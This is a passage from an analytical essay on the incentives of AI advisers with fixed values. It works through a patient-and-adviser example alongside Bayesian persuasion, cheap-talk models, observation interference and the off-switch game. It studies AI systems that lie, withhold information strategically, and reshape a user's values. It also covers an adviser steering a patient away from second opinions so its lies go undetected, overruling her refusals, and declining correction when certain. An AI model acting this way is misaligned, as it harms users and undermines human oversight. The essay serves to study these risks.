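V moves by α(M − V) + w(E − V)

E stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and w is how fast she learns from experience. The assistant pulls her toward its record of her values with strength α and updates that record at rate λ. An assistant with fixed values has λ set to zero. In that case, ignoring her neighbors and random drift, if α is 0.3, w is 0.1, her original values are at 0, and E has moved to 1, her values settle at 0.25, where the two pulls balance. If λ is above zero and E stays at 1, the record moves with her values, and they eventually reach 1.

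The model assumes the pull because people rely on their assistants and find them convincing. It doesn't derive the pull from anything the assistant gains, so it can't show that an AI with fixed values would hold people back, only what would follow if many such AIs did. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt as people change.

A fixed target can also fail without any influence on the user, because it can go out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which people's preferences shifted but the reward model stayed the same, which led to misalignment such as reward hacking.

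### Cases in which the gain runs through the person

Two examples in the appendix to the 2024 paper are closer to the patient's case. In the first, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four.

Charlie's initial reward function gives −1 to drinking one unit and 0 to drinking two. The best policy under the initial-reward objective is to frighten him into aiming for three, because he will then drink two. The AI gains one point a day by the initial function. But Charlie is more anxious and is failing again by his new standards, so his own rating at the time falls from −1 to −5.

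Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat implausible, but it shows that an AI with fixed values may benefit from moving a person's present values away from the fixed ones, rather than holding the person to what they used to want. The AI has an incentive to promote whichever present values produce the right behavior, and these differ from the values in U0 if the person's decision rule has some other fault.

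The same thing can happen to a patient who counts failure as −5, exactly as U0 does. Suppose she halves every percentage doctors tell her. Told 40%, she acts on 20%, at which accepting is worth −2, so she declines. If the adviser can't stop her from halving the percentages, it can still get her to accept by making failure matter less to her. At a believed 20%, she accepts once she counts failure as less bad than −2.5. The adviser then gains a point by changing values that already matched U0.

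The second example uses Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. The person cares about the score, which goes up by 25 points for each finished dish, and about which job she does. Her reward function adds θ for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion she puts in a pot moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate she delivers moves it halfway to 0.

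She starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. On the far side of the kitchen, she notices that she could drop an onion in a pot on her way back. This would help the score and take her almost no effort. But it would also move θ to one half, and she would then prefer to handle more onions and fewer plates. That division of labor is worse under her initial reward function, so the robot blocks her way to the pot.

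Every arrow in the diagram matters here. The robot changes the user's circumstances to keep her values from changing. If they changed, she would later act differently, and her initial function would score those actions lower. The adviser keeps the patient from visiting her friend for the same reason.

### How bad the result can be

Carroll and colleagues claim that maximizing the initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by real-time rewards, the ratings a person gives as events happen. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step of it at −10. Maximizing the initial reward still means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

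The −10 doesn't affect the AI's decision, because only the initial function counts. Replacing the −10 with −1,000 or −1,000,000 leaves the AI's behavior unchanged, so Derek's own total can fall without limit. This substitution is the whole idea of the proof, but the paper does not state the result as a theorem. Its formal theorem on influence incentives concerns the real-time objective.

The construction also applies to the patient. If she counts failure as −M instead of −15, she accepts when she believes the chance of success is at least M/(10 + M). Her acceptance is worth 4 − 0.6M by her present values.

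| Her present value for failure | A false report that is high enough | Gain by the fixed values | Worth by her present values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 60% | +1 | −5 |
| −100 | 91% | +1 | −56 |
| −1,000 | 99.1% | +1 | −596 |

The adviser will impose a loss of 596 for a gain of one, provided that she believes whatever it reports.

That proviso is one of several assumptions. The AI must be able to bring the person to the outcome, however much she would object if she understood it. It must also know how she will react, and the paper simply assumes that the AI knows her reward functions and how they change. The fixed values must also give no weight to her later dissatisfaction. Derek's ambition explicitly disregards his happiness, but most people's initial values would include a preference not to be miserable in the future.

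Giving that dissatisfaction some weight can discourage the lie, but it also gives the adviser a reason to change her values. Suppose the adviser's score were U0 plus one quarter of what the outcome is worth by the values she then holds. The lie would earn 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, so the adviser would not tell it. But the arrow from her present values to the score would be back. Soothing her until she doesn't mind failure would earn 1 plus a quarter of 4, or 2, which is more than it earned before.

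The claim also relies on real-time reward as its measure of harm, which is questionable. Adding up ratings from different times assumes that a −10 from Derek the poet is on the same scale as a rating from Derek the aspiring poet, an assumption philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues themselves construct a case in which a real-time objective goes against a person's wishes at every moment. In one state of mind, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. In the other, she rates being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. She prefers to be left alone in both, yet the AI keeps influencing her because that keeps her in the state with the higher ratings.

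If the patient's dread of failure is a distortion and not a value, −596 measures only how frightened she could be. The paper makes only the modest claim that leading someone into constant dissatisfaction to satisfy a goal she no longer holds seems undesirable, whatever the faults of real-time reward. That is enough to show that fixing her values in advance doesn't protect the person as she is now.

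### Good advice has the same diagram

A defender of fixed values can accept this arithmetic and deny that it amounts to manipulation. Advisers are useful because there is something to gain from influencing people. The honest report of a true 70% had the same arrows as the lie. Teaching assistants and therapy chatbots exist to change people. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues supports part of this reply, since it finds that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. Even a system with randomly set parameters could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), on how language models and their users shape each other's views, also grants that influence alone need not be harmful or irreversible.

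The 2024 paper contains an even better example for the defender. Diana is tired and lying on the couch with her phone. In this state, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge from her AI personal trainer. A nudge energizes her, and she then gives +100 to nudges and −100 to being left alone. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed, but no rule based only on rewards and transitions can distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that a complete model would include whatever makes the two cases different. They reply that eliciting all of this from people as rewards is very hard in practice.

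This example is also awkward for the defender. If the initial-reward objective rules out converting Bob, it must also rule out getting Diana off the couch, because the numbers are the only information it has about either case.

The reply is right that the diagram can't prove that an AI is manipulating anyone. But the claim at issue was that fixing the values removes the reason to manipulate, and a single counterexample refutes it. If the adviser can only report a percentage, and the true figure is 40%, its one-point gain comes entirely from reporting a false one. How often such cases arise depends on when honesty would have done as well, which can't be determined from the diagram.

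Kanwal and Tran's view of influence is close to the defender's. They think influence is unavoidable and not bad, but they reject fixed values as the target. They would have an AI maximize its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict the AI may cause between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

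Reflective endorsement would count against giving the patient the false "70%", because she still values failure at −15 and would rather have declined if she knew the facts. It would not count against soothing her, because a patient who has stopped minding failure endorses the result. Used alone, this limit would therefore push an AI to change values instead of beliefs. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how far an AI may shift a person's preferences or beliefs, which would cover the more extreme kinds of soothing. But the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it is manipulation. If the patient's −15 comes from fear, helping her back to −5 moves her by ten points, while soothing her to −6, just far enough that she signs the form, moves her by only nine.

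## When an assistant gains by deceiving a user whose values it serves

Accurate information can influence a user, so an AI that gains by influencing her doesn't always gain by misleading her. Under certain conditions, an AI with fixed values can do no better than tell her everything it knows. She must choose by the same utility function the AI maximizes, start with the same beliefs as the AI, update them correctly, and act on what she learns. Communicating with her must also not itself reduce that utility.

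Suppose the patient meets all four conditions, so she counts failure as −5, the same value it has under U0. An honest report then leads her to choose the option with the higher value under U0. A false report either leaves her choice unchanged or makes her choose the worse one. So the adviser can't gain by lying, whatever the true chance of success is.

It can't gain by keeping quiet either. A standard result in decision theory is that information never has a negative expected value for someone who decides alone and reasons correctly. She can always ignore a message m and do what she would have done without it, so

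E_m[max_a E(U | a, m)] ≥ max_a E(U | a)

The left side is what she can expect if she picks her action a after hearing the message, and the right side is what she can expect if she picks it before. Suppose half of all patients have a 70% chance and half have a 10% chance, and only the adviser can tell which group a patient is in. Without advice, she assumes 40%, accepts, and gets +1 on average. If the adviser tells her which group she is in, she gets +5.5 by accepting at 70% and 0 by declining at 10%, which averages +2.75, a gain of 1.75. The adviser maximizes the same function, so it also gains 1.75.

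The argument shows that honesty is never worse than deception, but the two can be equally good. A patient who counts failure as −5 accepts at 40%, and she also accepts if the adviser tells her 70%. The adviser scores +1 either way, so it has no reason to prefer the truth or the lie. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about AI systems that act only by producing text. People may find these systems' explanations easy to follow, but the systems still need incentives to give true and useful ones.

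Honesty also helps only if the other party listens. In *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, Wolitzky shows that when two parties have the same interests, there is an equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither party can do better by changing only its own) in which the informed party reveals everything. But there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

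### When one of the conditions fails

The table compares an honest report of 40% with a false report of 70% for three patients.

| How she counts failure | After "40%" | After "70%" | The adviser's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, as U0 does | accepts, +1 | accepts, +1 | 0 |
| −15, because fear distorts her judgment | declines, 0 | accepts, +1 | +1 |
| −15, because her values have changed | declines, 0 | accepts, +1 | +1 |

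The last two rows are identical because the adviser's score depends only on what she does and what the treatment is worth under U0, not on why she refuses. An adviser that maximizes U0 would tell the lie in both cases, even if it knew which case it faced.

A gap can also open when the patient weighs success and failure exactly as U0 does but starts with different beliefs. Suppose the adviser thinks the treatment has a 25% chance of working before it looks at her scan. The scan shows a pattern that is twice as common among people the treatment helps, which raises the adviser's estimate to 40%. The patient has seen two relatives go through failed treatments and starts at 10%. The same pattern raises her estimate to only 18%, so she declines. If the adviser claims that the pattern is five times as common, her estimate rises to 36% and she accepts. The exaggeration is worth +1 by the adviser's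 beliefs, but accepting is worth −2.3 by the patient's beliefs, given what the scan really shows.

Economists have studied this condition too. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy and can first run a public trial of it. If the two share a prior, no trial she could design would raise the effort she expects from him. Alonso and Câmara contrast this case with one in which the priors differ. Kosoy's criterion scores the AI by the user's own initial beliefs, so in the patient's case it would remove the difference between the adviser's prior and hers. The adviser would also start at 10%, reach 18%, and agree that she should decline. But it would share any mistakes in her initial beliefs.

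The patient from the last section who halves every percentage does not meet the condition about updating. If the adviser tells her 80%, she believes the true figure, 40%, and accepts. The false report gains a point because it gives her an accurate belief, whereas an honest report of 40% would have led her to believe 20%.

The condition about communication works differently, because an AI that can't say everything may have a reason to hide something even from a user who agrees with it completely. Suppose the hospital's form lists five treatments, and the adviser can only strike out lines. Three of the treatments would react badly with the patient's other medicines. If the adviser strikes out those three, the patient loses true information about what the hospital offers but is better off.

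### Withholding from a patient who reasons correctly

Lies only work if the patient believes them, and a careful patient who knows how her adviser behaves would not believe the false 70%. But the adviser can still gain by withholding information from her.

Suppose half of patients have a 90% chance of success and half have a 40% chance. The adviser knows which group a patient is in, but the patient doesn't. She knows the proportions and the adviser's policy, and she reasons without error. She now counts failure as −15, so she accepts only if she thinks her chance of success is at least 60%.

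| | The adviser tells her which group she is in | The adviser says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 90% or 40% | 65% |
| What she does | accepts at 90%, declines at 40% | always accepts |
| Average by the fixed values | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Average by her present values | 3.75 | 1.25 |

With full disclosure, only the patients with a 90% chance accept. Accepting is worth 8.5 for each of them under the fixed values U0, and they make up half of all patients, so the average score is 4.25. If the adviser says nothing, every patient believes her chance is 65%, the average of the two groups, and accepts. The average score rises to 15 × 0.65 − 5, or 4.75. The extra half point comes from the other half of the patients, who have a 40% chance and gain one point each under U0.

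Accepting at 90% is worth 7.5 by her present values, and accepting at 40% is worth −5. Disclosure therefore gives her an average of 3.75, and silence gives her an average of 1.25. The adviser gains half a point by staying silent, and she loses 2.5 points.

The adviser does this without saying anything false or giving her a false belief. Her 65% is the right estimate given what she knows, and across many such patients the treatment will work 65% of the time. Even if she knew that the adviser was withholding the scan and why, she would still accept, because by her own values accepting at 65% is better than declining.

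Silence can't leave her worse off than having no adviser, since she would believe 65% either way. Neither can any policy that she knows and reasons about correctly, because she could ignore the advice. In these cases, she loses only relative to the honest report. But a lie that she believes can leave her worse off than if she had never consulted anyone.

### Choosing what to reveal in advance

The withholding case is an instance of a problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) solved in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their problem, a sender chooses what information a receiver will get. The receiver knows how the sender chose it, updates correctly, and acts.

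In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance is at least 50%. She would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation revealed the whole truth, and none if it revealed nothing. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when he is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for the 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with this result has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

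The only limit on the sender is that the receiver's beliefs, averaged over everything she might learn, must equal her initial belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a distribution of beliefs Bayes plausible. To find the best policy, they plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. The height of that curve at her initial belief is the highest average payoff the sender can get.

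This method shows that no policy beats silence in the half-and-half case, because everyone already accepts when the adviser stays silent. The adviser needs a subtler policy if one patient in five has a 90% chance and the other four have a 40% chance. The average chance is then 50%, so a patient who hears nothing declines. Full disclosure leads the top fifth to accept, which is worth 1.7 by the fixed values.

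The adviser's best policy is to say "go ahead" to everyone with a 90% chance and to three in eight of those with a 40% chance. Out of 100 patients, 20 from the first group and 30 from the second are told to go ahead. Their average chance is exactly 60%, so they all accept. The adviser's score rises from 1.7 to 2, while the patients' average score by their present values falls from 1.5 to zero, which is what they would have got with no adviser.

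Her gain of zero is typical of such policies. In the prosecutor's case, the judge is exactly indifferent whenever she convicts, because if she were any more confident, the prosecutor could get more innocent defendants convicted. Similarly, the adviser adds patients with a 40% chance to the group it tells to go ahead until patients in that group are only just willing to accept. Patients it doesn't tell to go ahead learn for certain that they have a 40% chance.

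They also found that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender reveals. In the half-and-half case, if the patient counts failure as −25, which is further from U0 than −15, she accepts only when she thinks the chance of success is above about 71%. If the adviser says nothing, she puts that chance at 65% and refuses, so the adviser has to tell the truth to about two in five of the lower group. When she counts failure as −15, it tells her nothing. A user whose values have drifted a little may therefore learn less from her adviser than one whose values have drifted far.

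However, the adviser does not always gain by withholding information when the user's decision rule differs from U0. Suppose she is choosing a dose, and the dose she would pick if she knew everything is always 10 mg below the best one by U0. Hiding information can't raise her average dose, because her beliefs must still average out to the truth. It only makes her dose fit her condition less well. If the adviser's loss is the square of the distance from the best dose, it does best by disclosing everything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist and a politician, full disclosure is best when the lobbyist's ideal policy moves more than half as much with the facts as the politician's does, however extreme the position the lobbyist leans toward.

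All of this assumes that the sender commits to a policy and can't distort the result afterwards. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same even if the sender can hide results, provided he can't fake them and the receiver knows which investigation he ran. Kamenica's 2019 review mentions a similar equivalence for a sender who publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. An adviser could therefore withhold information by choosing not to order the scan. An AI that follows one published rule for every patient comes close to this kind of commitment if patients can check that it follows the rule.

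### When the AI cannot commit

If the adviser can say anything after seeing the scan, she has to consider what it would say for each possible result. Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because they can't be verified and sending them doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic paper on cheap talk, shows that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth is in. If the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

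A dosing example shows why the adviser would not honestly report an exact dose. Suppose the dose the user would choose if she knew everything is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 mg, and the best dose by U0 is 10 mg higher. If she took the adviser's reports literally, it would add 10 mg to each report. Since she knows this, she would subtract 10 mg, and the adviser would then have a reason to add more.

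Only a vague report remains credible. The adviser can say "low" when the figure is below 30 and "high" when it is above, and she takes 15 mg or 65 mg accordingly. This is stable because an adviser who sees a figure of exactly 30 wants her to take 40 mg, which is 25 mg from both doses. It prefers "low" for any smaller figure and "high" for any larger one. With a gap of 2 mg, the adviser could distinguish up to five ranges. With a gap of 25 mg or more, its reports would tell her nothing about the figure.

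Vague reports leave both the adviser and the user worse off than truthful ones would. If the adviser could bind itself to tell the truth, its average squared error would be 100 and the user's would be zero. With vague reports, the adviser's error is about 408 and the user's is 308. So when the user expects lies, an AI with fixed values would benefit from losing the ability to tell them.

The effect can be more extreme in the yes-or-no treatment case. The adviser wants every patient to accept, whether her chance is 90% or 40%, so "go ahead" would reveal nothing about the scan. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case where every equilibrium is uninformative. The adviser loses nothing when the two groups are the same size, since an uninformed patient accepts anyway. But if only one in five patients has the 90% chance, an uninformed patient declines and the adviser scores zero, compared with 1.7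 for honest disclosure.

Recommendations become believable again if both sets of values favor declining for some patients. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The adviser recommends the treatment whenever the chance is above one third, which is exactly when U0 favors it. A recommendation then implies an average chance of two thirds, so she follows it. The adviser scores 3.33 on average, compared with 2.8 if it gave her the exact figure. By her present values, she gets 1.11 instead of 2. The adviser can do this without commitment or lies, as long as it gives recommendations instead of numbers.

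She could refuse to act on recommendations without seeing the scan. If the adviser can show a real scan but can't forge one, she might assume the worst whenever it shows her nothing. In the half-and-half case, it would then have to show her every 90% scan, and its score would fall from 4.75 back to 4.25. But if the adviser knows she will accept recommendations without seeing a scan, it doesn't need to show her any. Both patterns are stable, so the result depends on what each expects of the other.

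Most real advice falls between cheap talk and hard proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik (2009), studies a sender who can lie but incurs a penalty for it. In the basic treatment example, any penalty above one point would deter the false claim of 70%, but it would not deter silence.

### Hiding things from a user who shares the assistant's goals

So far, except when it could only strike lines off a form, the adviser has gained by misleading or withholding because the patient's decisions or beliefs differed from its own. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants with no such conflict. In its model, a person and an assistant maximize the same fixed reward function. Only the person knows exactly what the function is, and each of them sees only part of the world.

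They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward while giving the person a strictly more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if deleting or scrambling parts of the first can reproduce the second, but not the other way round. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. Interference leaves her less certain, as with the patient's 65%, but not systematically wrong.

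The results depend on what the assistant knows and how the person behaves. If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person could work out everything it observes from her own observations, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it never interferes. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she can see whether the installation failed and runs the experiment only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the log.

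An assistant that has private information may have to interfere with what the user sees. Emmons and colleagues describe a person looking at a list of software versions. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues also prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies requires such interference.

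This doesn't contradict the rule that information never hurts, because that rule is about one person deciding alone. Here, removing an entry is also the assistant's only way of telling her something. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more about what will work from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing how much the person learns when she knows the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. The proof extends the value-of-information argument by replacing the assistant's policy with a more informative one and letting the person scramble the extra information herself if she needs to.

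If the assistant can send the person unlimited information, it also has no need to edit the list, because it can say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading takes time, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

The person's own behavior gives the assistant two more reasons to interfere. One is to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to know whether she would prefer one with graphics processors for a later job. It disguises one of the two as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. In principle, she could signal her preference through an agreed code, such as always picking the first machine if she likes graphics processors. But if she simply picks whichever machine looks better to her, the optimal assistant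 has to use the disguise, even if it can send her messages. If she can also send messages to the assistant, the disguise is unnecessary because she can tell it what she wants.

The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the better it is, but often chooses wrongly when the options are close in value. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better one. In their example, one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 points. She can learn which setting is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4 points. At β = 1, she then picks correctly about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 points on average. With the manual, her average is only 3.86 because she makes more mistakes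 when the difference is 1 point. For every positive β, there is some game in which the optimal assistant must interfere for this reason, even though neither side has private information.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to see how these pressures interact. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees one quality of every product, the assistant sees the other quality of some products, and the assistant can hide up to four products before the person chooses. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant knew two hidden qualities and the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her only one to choose. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products lowered the reward more, because it kept her from using what she knew. When the assistant had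 no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products. The simulated person follows a formula, so these results show how the incentives work in this game but don't measure how often they arise with real users.

Editing the list is signalling, and it would be odd to object to it as long as she knows the list is filtered or would be glad to learn that. The disguised computer is harder to defend. If she takes the choice at face value, the assistant has given her a false belief about what is on offer in order to get something from her that it could have asked for. Emmons and colleagues defend the case on the grounds that constant questions would be a burden. That is a reason to ask fewer questions, but it doesn't justify faking a choice.

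The short summary is acceptable while the user can open the manual with a click. But the same reasoning led the simulated assistant to hide four products out of five, which left the user no choice. The difference is whether she can still get at what the assistant left out. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference.

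The patient whose assistant withholds her scan doesn't fit the signalling case. The assistant could tell her the figure in one sentence, but it stays silent because she would understand the figure and act on it. Its silence is interference even when she knows its whole policy, and it needs that silence to get its best score. The theorem that rules out such a need assumes that she and the assistant maximize the same function. If her −15 is a mistake, her case resembles the one with the summary, since the assistant hides information to protect her from an error. If her values have changed, her case falls outside the model, which holds the person's reward function constant.

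### Repeated dealings and trust

A patient who catches her adviser lying may stop listening to it, which is a loss for an adviser that maximizes U0. In the group where one patient in five has a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance, honest advice is worth 1.7 points on average by the fixed values. A patient who ignores advice declines and gets 0, so losing her trust lowers U0 by an average of 1.7 points for each similar future decision.

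If n such decisions remain and she discovers a lie with probability c, a lie that gains the adviser one point now loses it 1.7cn points on average later, because she trusts it less. With one more decision to come, the adviser gains by lying unless the chance of discovery is above 59%. With ten to come, that threshold falls to about 6%. An adviser that expects to deal with her for years therefore has much less reason to lie than one she consults once, and in her last consultation it has no reason of this kind to be honest.

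However, a lie about a probability is hard to catch from one outcome. If the adviser says a treatment has a 70% chance of working, the true chance is 40%, and the treatment fails, the patient has learned very little, because a treatment with a 70% chance still fails three times in ten. But suppose 20 patients are told 70% and only eight recover. If the true chance were 70%, so few would recover only about once in 200 times. No single patient will have 20 such treatments, but a hospital that compares the adviser's reports with the results across all its patients would soon notice the lies.

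The penalty also applies only if the adviser is caught lying, so the adviser gains by making discovery less likely. With ten decisions to come and a 20% chance that a second doctor exposes the lie, lying has an expected value of −2.4. If the adviser can cut that chance to 2% by talking her out of seeing the second doctor, the value rises to +0.66. The threat of lost trust can therefore give the adviser a new reason to steer her, this time away from people who could check what it says.

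The need to keep a patient's trust doesn't discourage an adviser from withholding information when she already knows it does so, because she has nothing to discover. Trust may even make withholding more effective. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention reputation as an informal way for a sender to commit to a policy. The adviser that tells some patients with a 40% chance to go ahead depends on such a commitment, since without one it would tell everybody to go ahead and nobody would listen. A public record could provide that commitment by showing patients that the adviser says "go ahead" to half of them and that six in ten of those recover, as its policy implies. The adviser would deserve its reputation for accuracy, and it would score 2 by the fixed values instead of the 1.7 it would get by telling each patient her own chance.

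## Whether a user's earlier values may overrule her present wishes

An adviser that can start the treatment itself does not need to mislead the patient. It can tell her the true figure of 40%, hear her refuse, and treat her anyway. This is paternalism without deception, so objecting to it requires a different argument from those against lying.

### Mistaken means and changed ends

The two explanations of the patient's −15 need to be considered separately. The frightened patient still counts failure as −5 but panics when she has to decide, so she is failing to get what she wants. The changed patient watched a friend go through a failed treatment, thought about it for a month, and now wants something else.

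In *Why Nudge?* (2014), Cass Sunstein distinguishes means paternalism, which corrects how a person pursues her own goals, from ends paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. A satellite navigation system is a mild case of means paternalism. It suggests a better route, but the driver picks the destination and can ignore the advice.

The best argument for overruling the frightened patient is that the reason for doing so comes from her own goals, not from someone else's idea of the good life. Once the panic has passed, she might complain that the adviser let her refuse. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, accepted something similar in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

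But the patient has been warned, knows the true odds, and still says no. Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, others should warn a person and leave the decision to him, because only he can judge whether the risk is worth taking. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too agitated to reflect. So his argument would permit overruling the frightened patient only if she were too afraid to reflect, and the adviser would need evidence of this other than her refusal.

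A patient whose values have changed is a harder case for a paternalist. A defender of fixed values can still ask why values should take priority just because they are recent. Advertising, bad company and grief change people's values, and an AI that always follows a user's latest values doesn't protect her from whoever shaped them, including the AI itself, whereas her earlier values at least predate the AI's influence.

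The reply is that the patient has learned something since her values changed. Before her friend's illness, she had never seen what a failed treatment does to someone, so her −5 was based on less information. She is also the one who will live with the result, and only her present self can hear a reason and answer it. If her earlier values can overrule her, she can't correct any that were wrong.

An AI that maximizes fixed values treats the two patients alike, because its only goal is to satisfy U0, the values fixed in advance. Judged by U0, the AI interferes only with a patient's means to her ends (means paternalism), even when she would say that it is overriding the ends themselves.

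### When an earlier self has authority

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard case for siding with an earlier self. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them and asks her to revoke the document, she should think of the man asking as a corrupted later self.

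In middle age, the husband asks his wife to break the promise she made him when he was young. Parfit suggests that she may feel she has obligations to two different people. She made her promise to the young man she married, and she may think that her present husband can't release her from it.

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to override her later wishes. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to bind him tighter if he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder sign similar agreements while they are well, asking their doctors to admit them during a manic episode even if they then object. Alice's request that her AI assistant refuse any later order for unhealthy food is a small Ulysses contract.

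People find these cases persuasive for reasons that a fixed utility function leaves out. Ulysses foresaw the particular change in his values and asked others to resist it. He expected it to end within the hour, and he would be glad afterwards that they had resisted. His values before and after the change agree, and only those he holds during it differ. A patient would be in much the same position if she told her adviser in March that she always panics the night before a procedure and asked it to hold her to her decision.

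The nobleman also foresaw his change and asked for help against it, but his new values may last for the rest of his life, in which case no later self will thank his wife. His case is compelling partly because the peasants have an interest in the land and his wife gave her word. If he had instead bound himself at 25 to undergo surgery at 50, far fewer people would think his wife should hold him to it.

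The changed patient made no such request. She did not foresee her friend's illness, she regards her new view as an improvement, and the decision is mostly about her own body. Her earlier values seem to give the adviser a reason to argue with her, and perhaps to ask whether she is still in shock, but not to treat her against her will.

The user arguably signed a contract when she switched the adviser on, since Kosoy's criterion describes an AI that a user would rationally choose to run. But this contract would cover every future decision, name no particular danger, and never expire, whereas Ulysses asked to be tied up only for one stretch of coast.

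Carroll and colleagues touch on another difference when they discuss research on self-control. People often break their own plans, so they turn to partners who will hold them to those plans. They point out that an AI assistant can commit to a plan more credibly than a human partner can, provided the user can't switch it off. The wife could change her mind about her promise, and the crew could have untied Ulysses if the ship had caught fire.

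### Why a certain AI has no reason to accept correction

Whether an AI would let its user switch it off is the subject of a simple game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot R three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a human H and wait. If it waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan is worth U to H, and switching off is worth 0. R maximizes H's utility but may be unsure what U is. Its incentive to wait is

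Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

π(U) is the probability that H lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U. The first term is what R expects from waiting, and the other is the best it can expect from deciding alone.

If H always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever R is unsure whether the plan would turn out well or badly, because H's decision then gives R information about U. But if R is certain of U, it can learn nothing about U from H, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then optimal only if H never errs. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is certain of what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

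The patient's numbers show how fast the incentive shrinks. Suppose the adviser believes that, before it could influence her, she probably valued failure at −5, which makes the treatment worth +1. The only other possibility it considers is that she valued failure at −15, which makes the treatment worth −5. Suppose also that she never accepts when her fixed values favor refusing, but sometimes refuses when they favor accepting.

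| Adviser's confidence in −5 | Treating her without asking | Waiting, if she never errs | It waits only if her chance of a wrong refusal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.40 | +0.90 | 56% |
| 95% | +0.70 | +0.95 | 26% |
| 99% | +0.94 | +0.99 | 5% |
| 100% | +1 | +1 | 0% |

An adviser that is 90% sure of a patient's values defers to her even if she is wrong half the time. At 99%, it overrules her unless she is right about 19 times in 20. The adviser is equally committed to her values in every row of the table, but it is surer of them in the lower rows.

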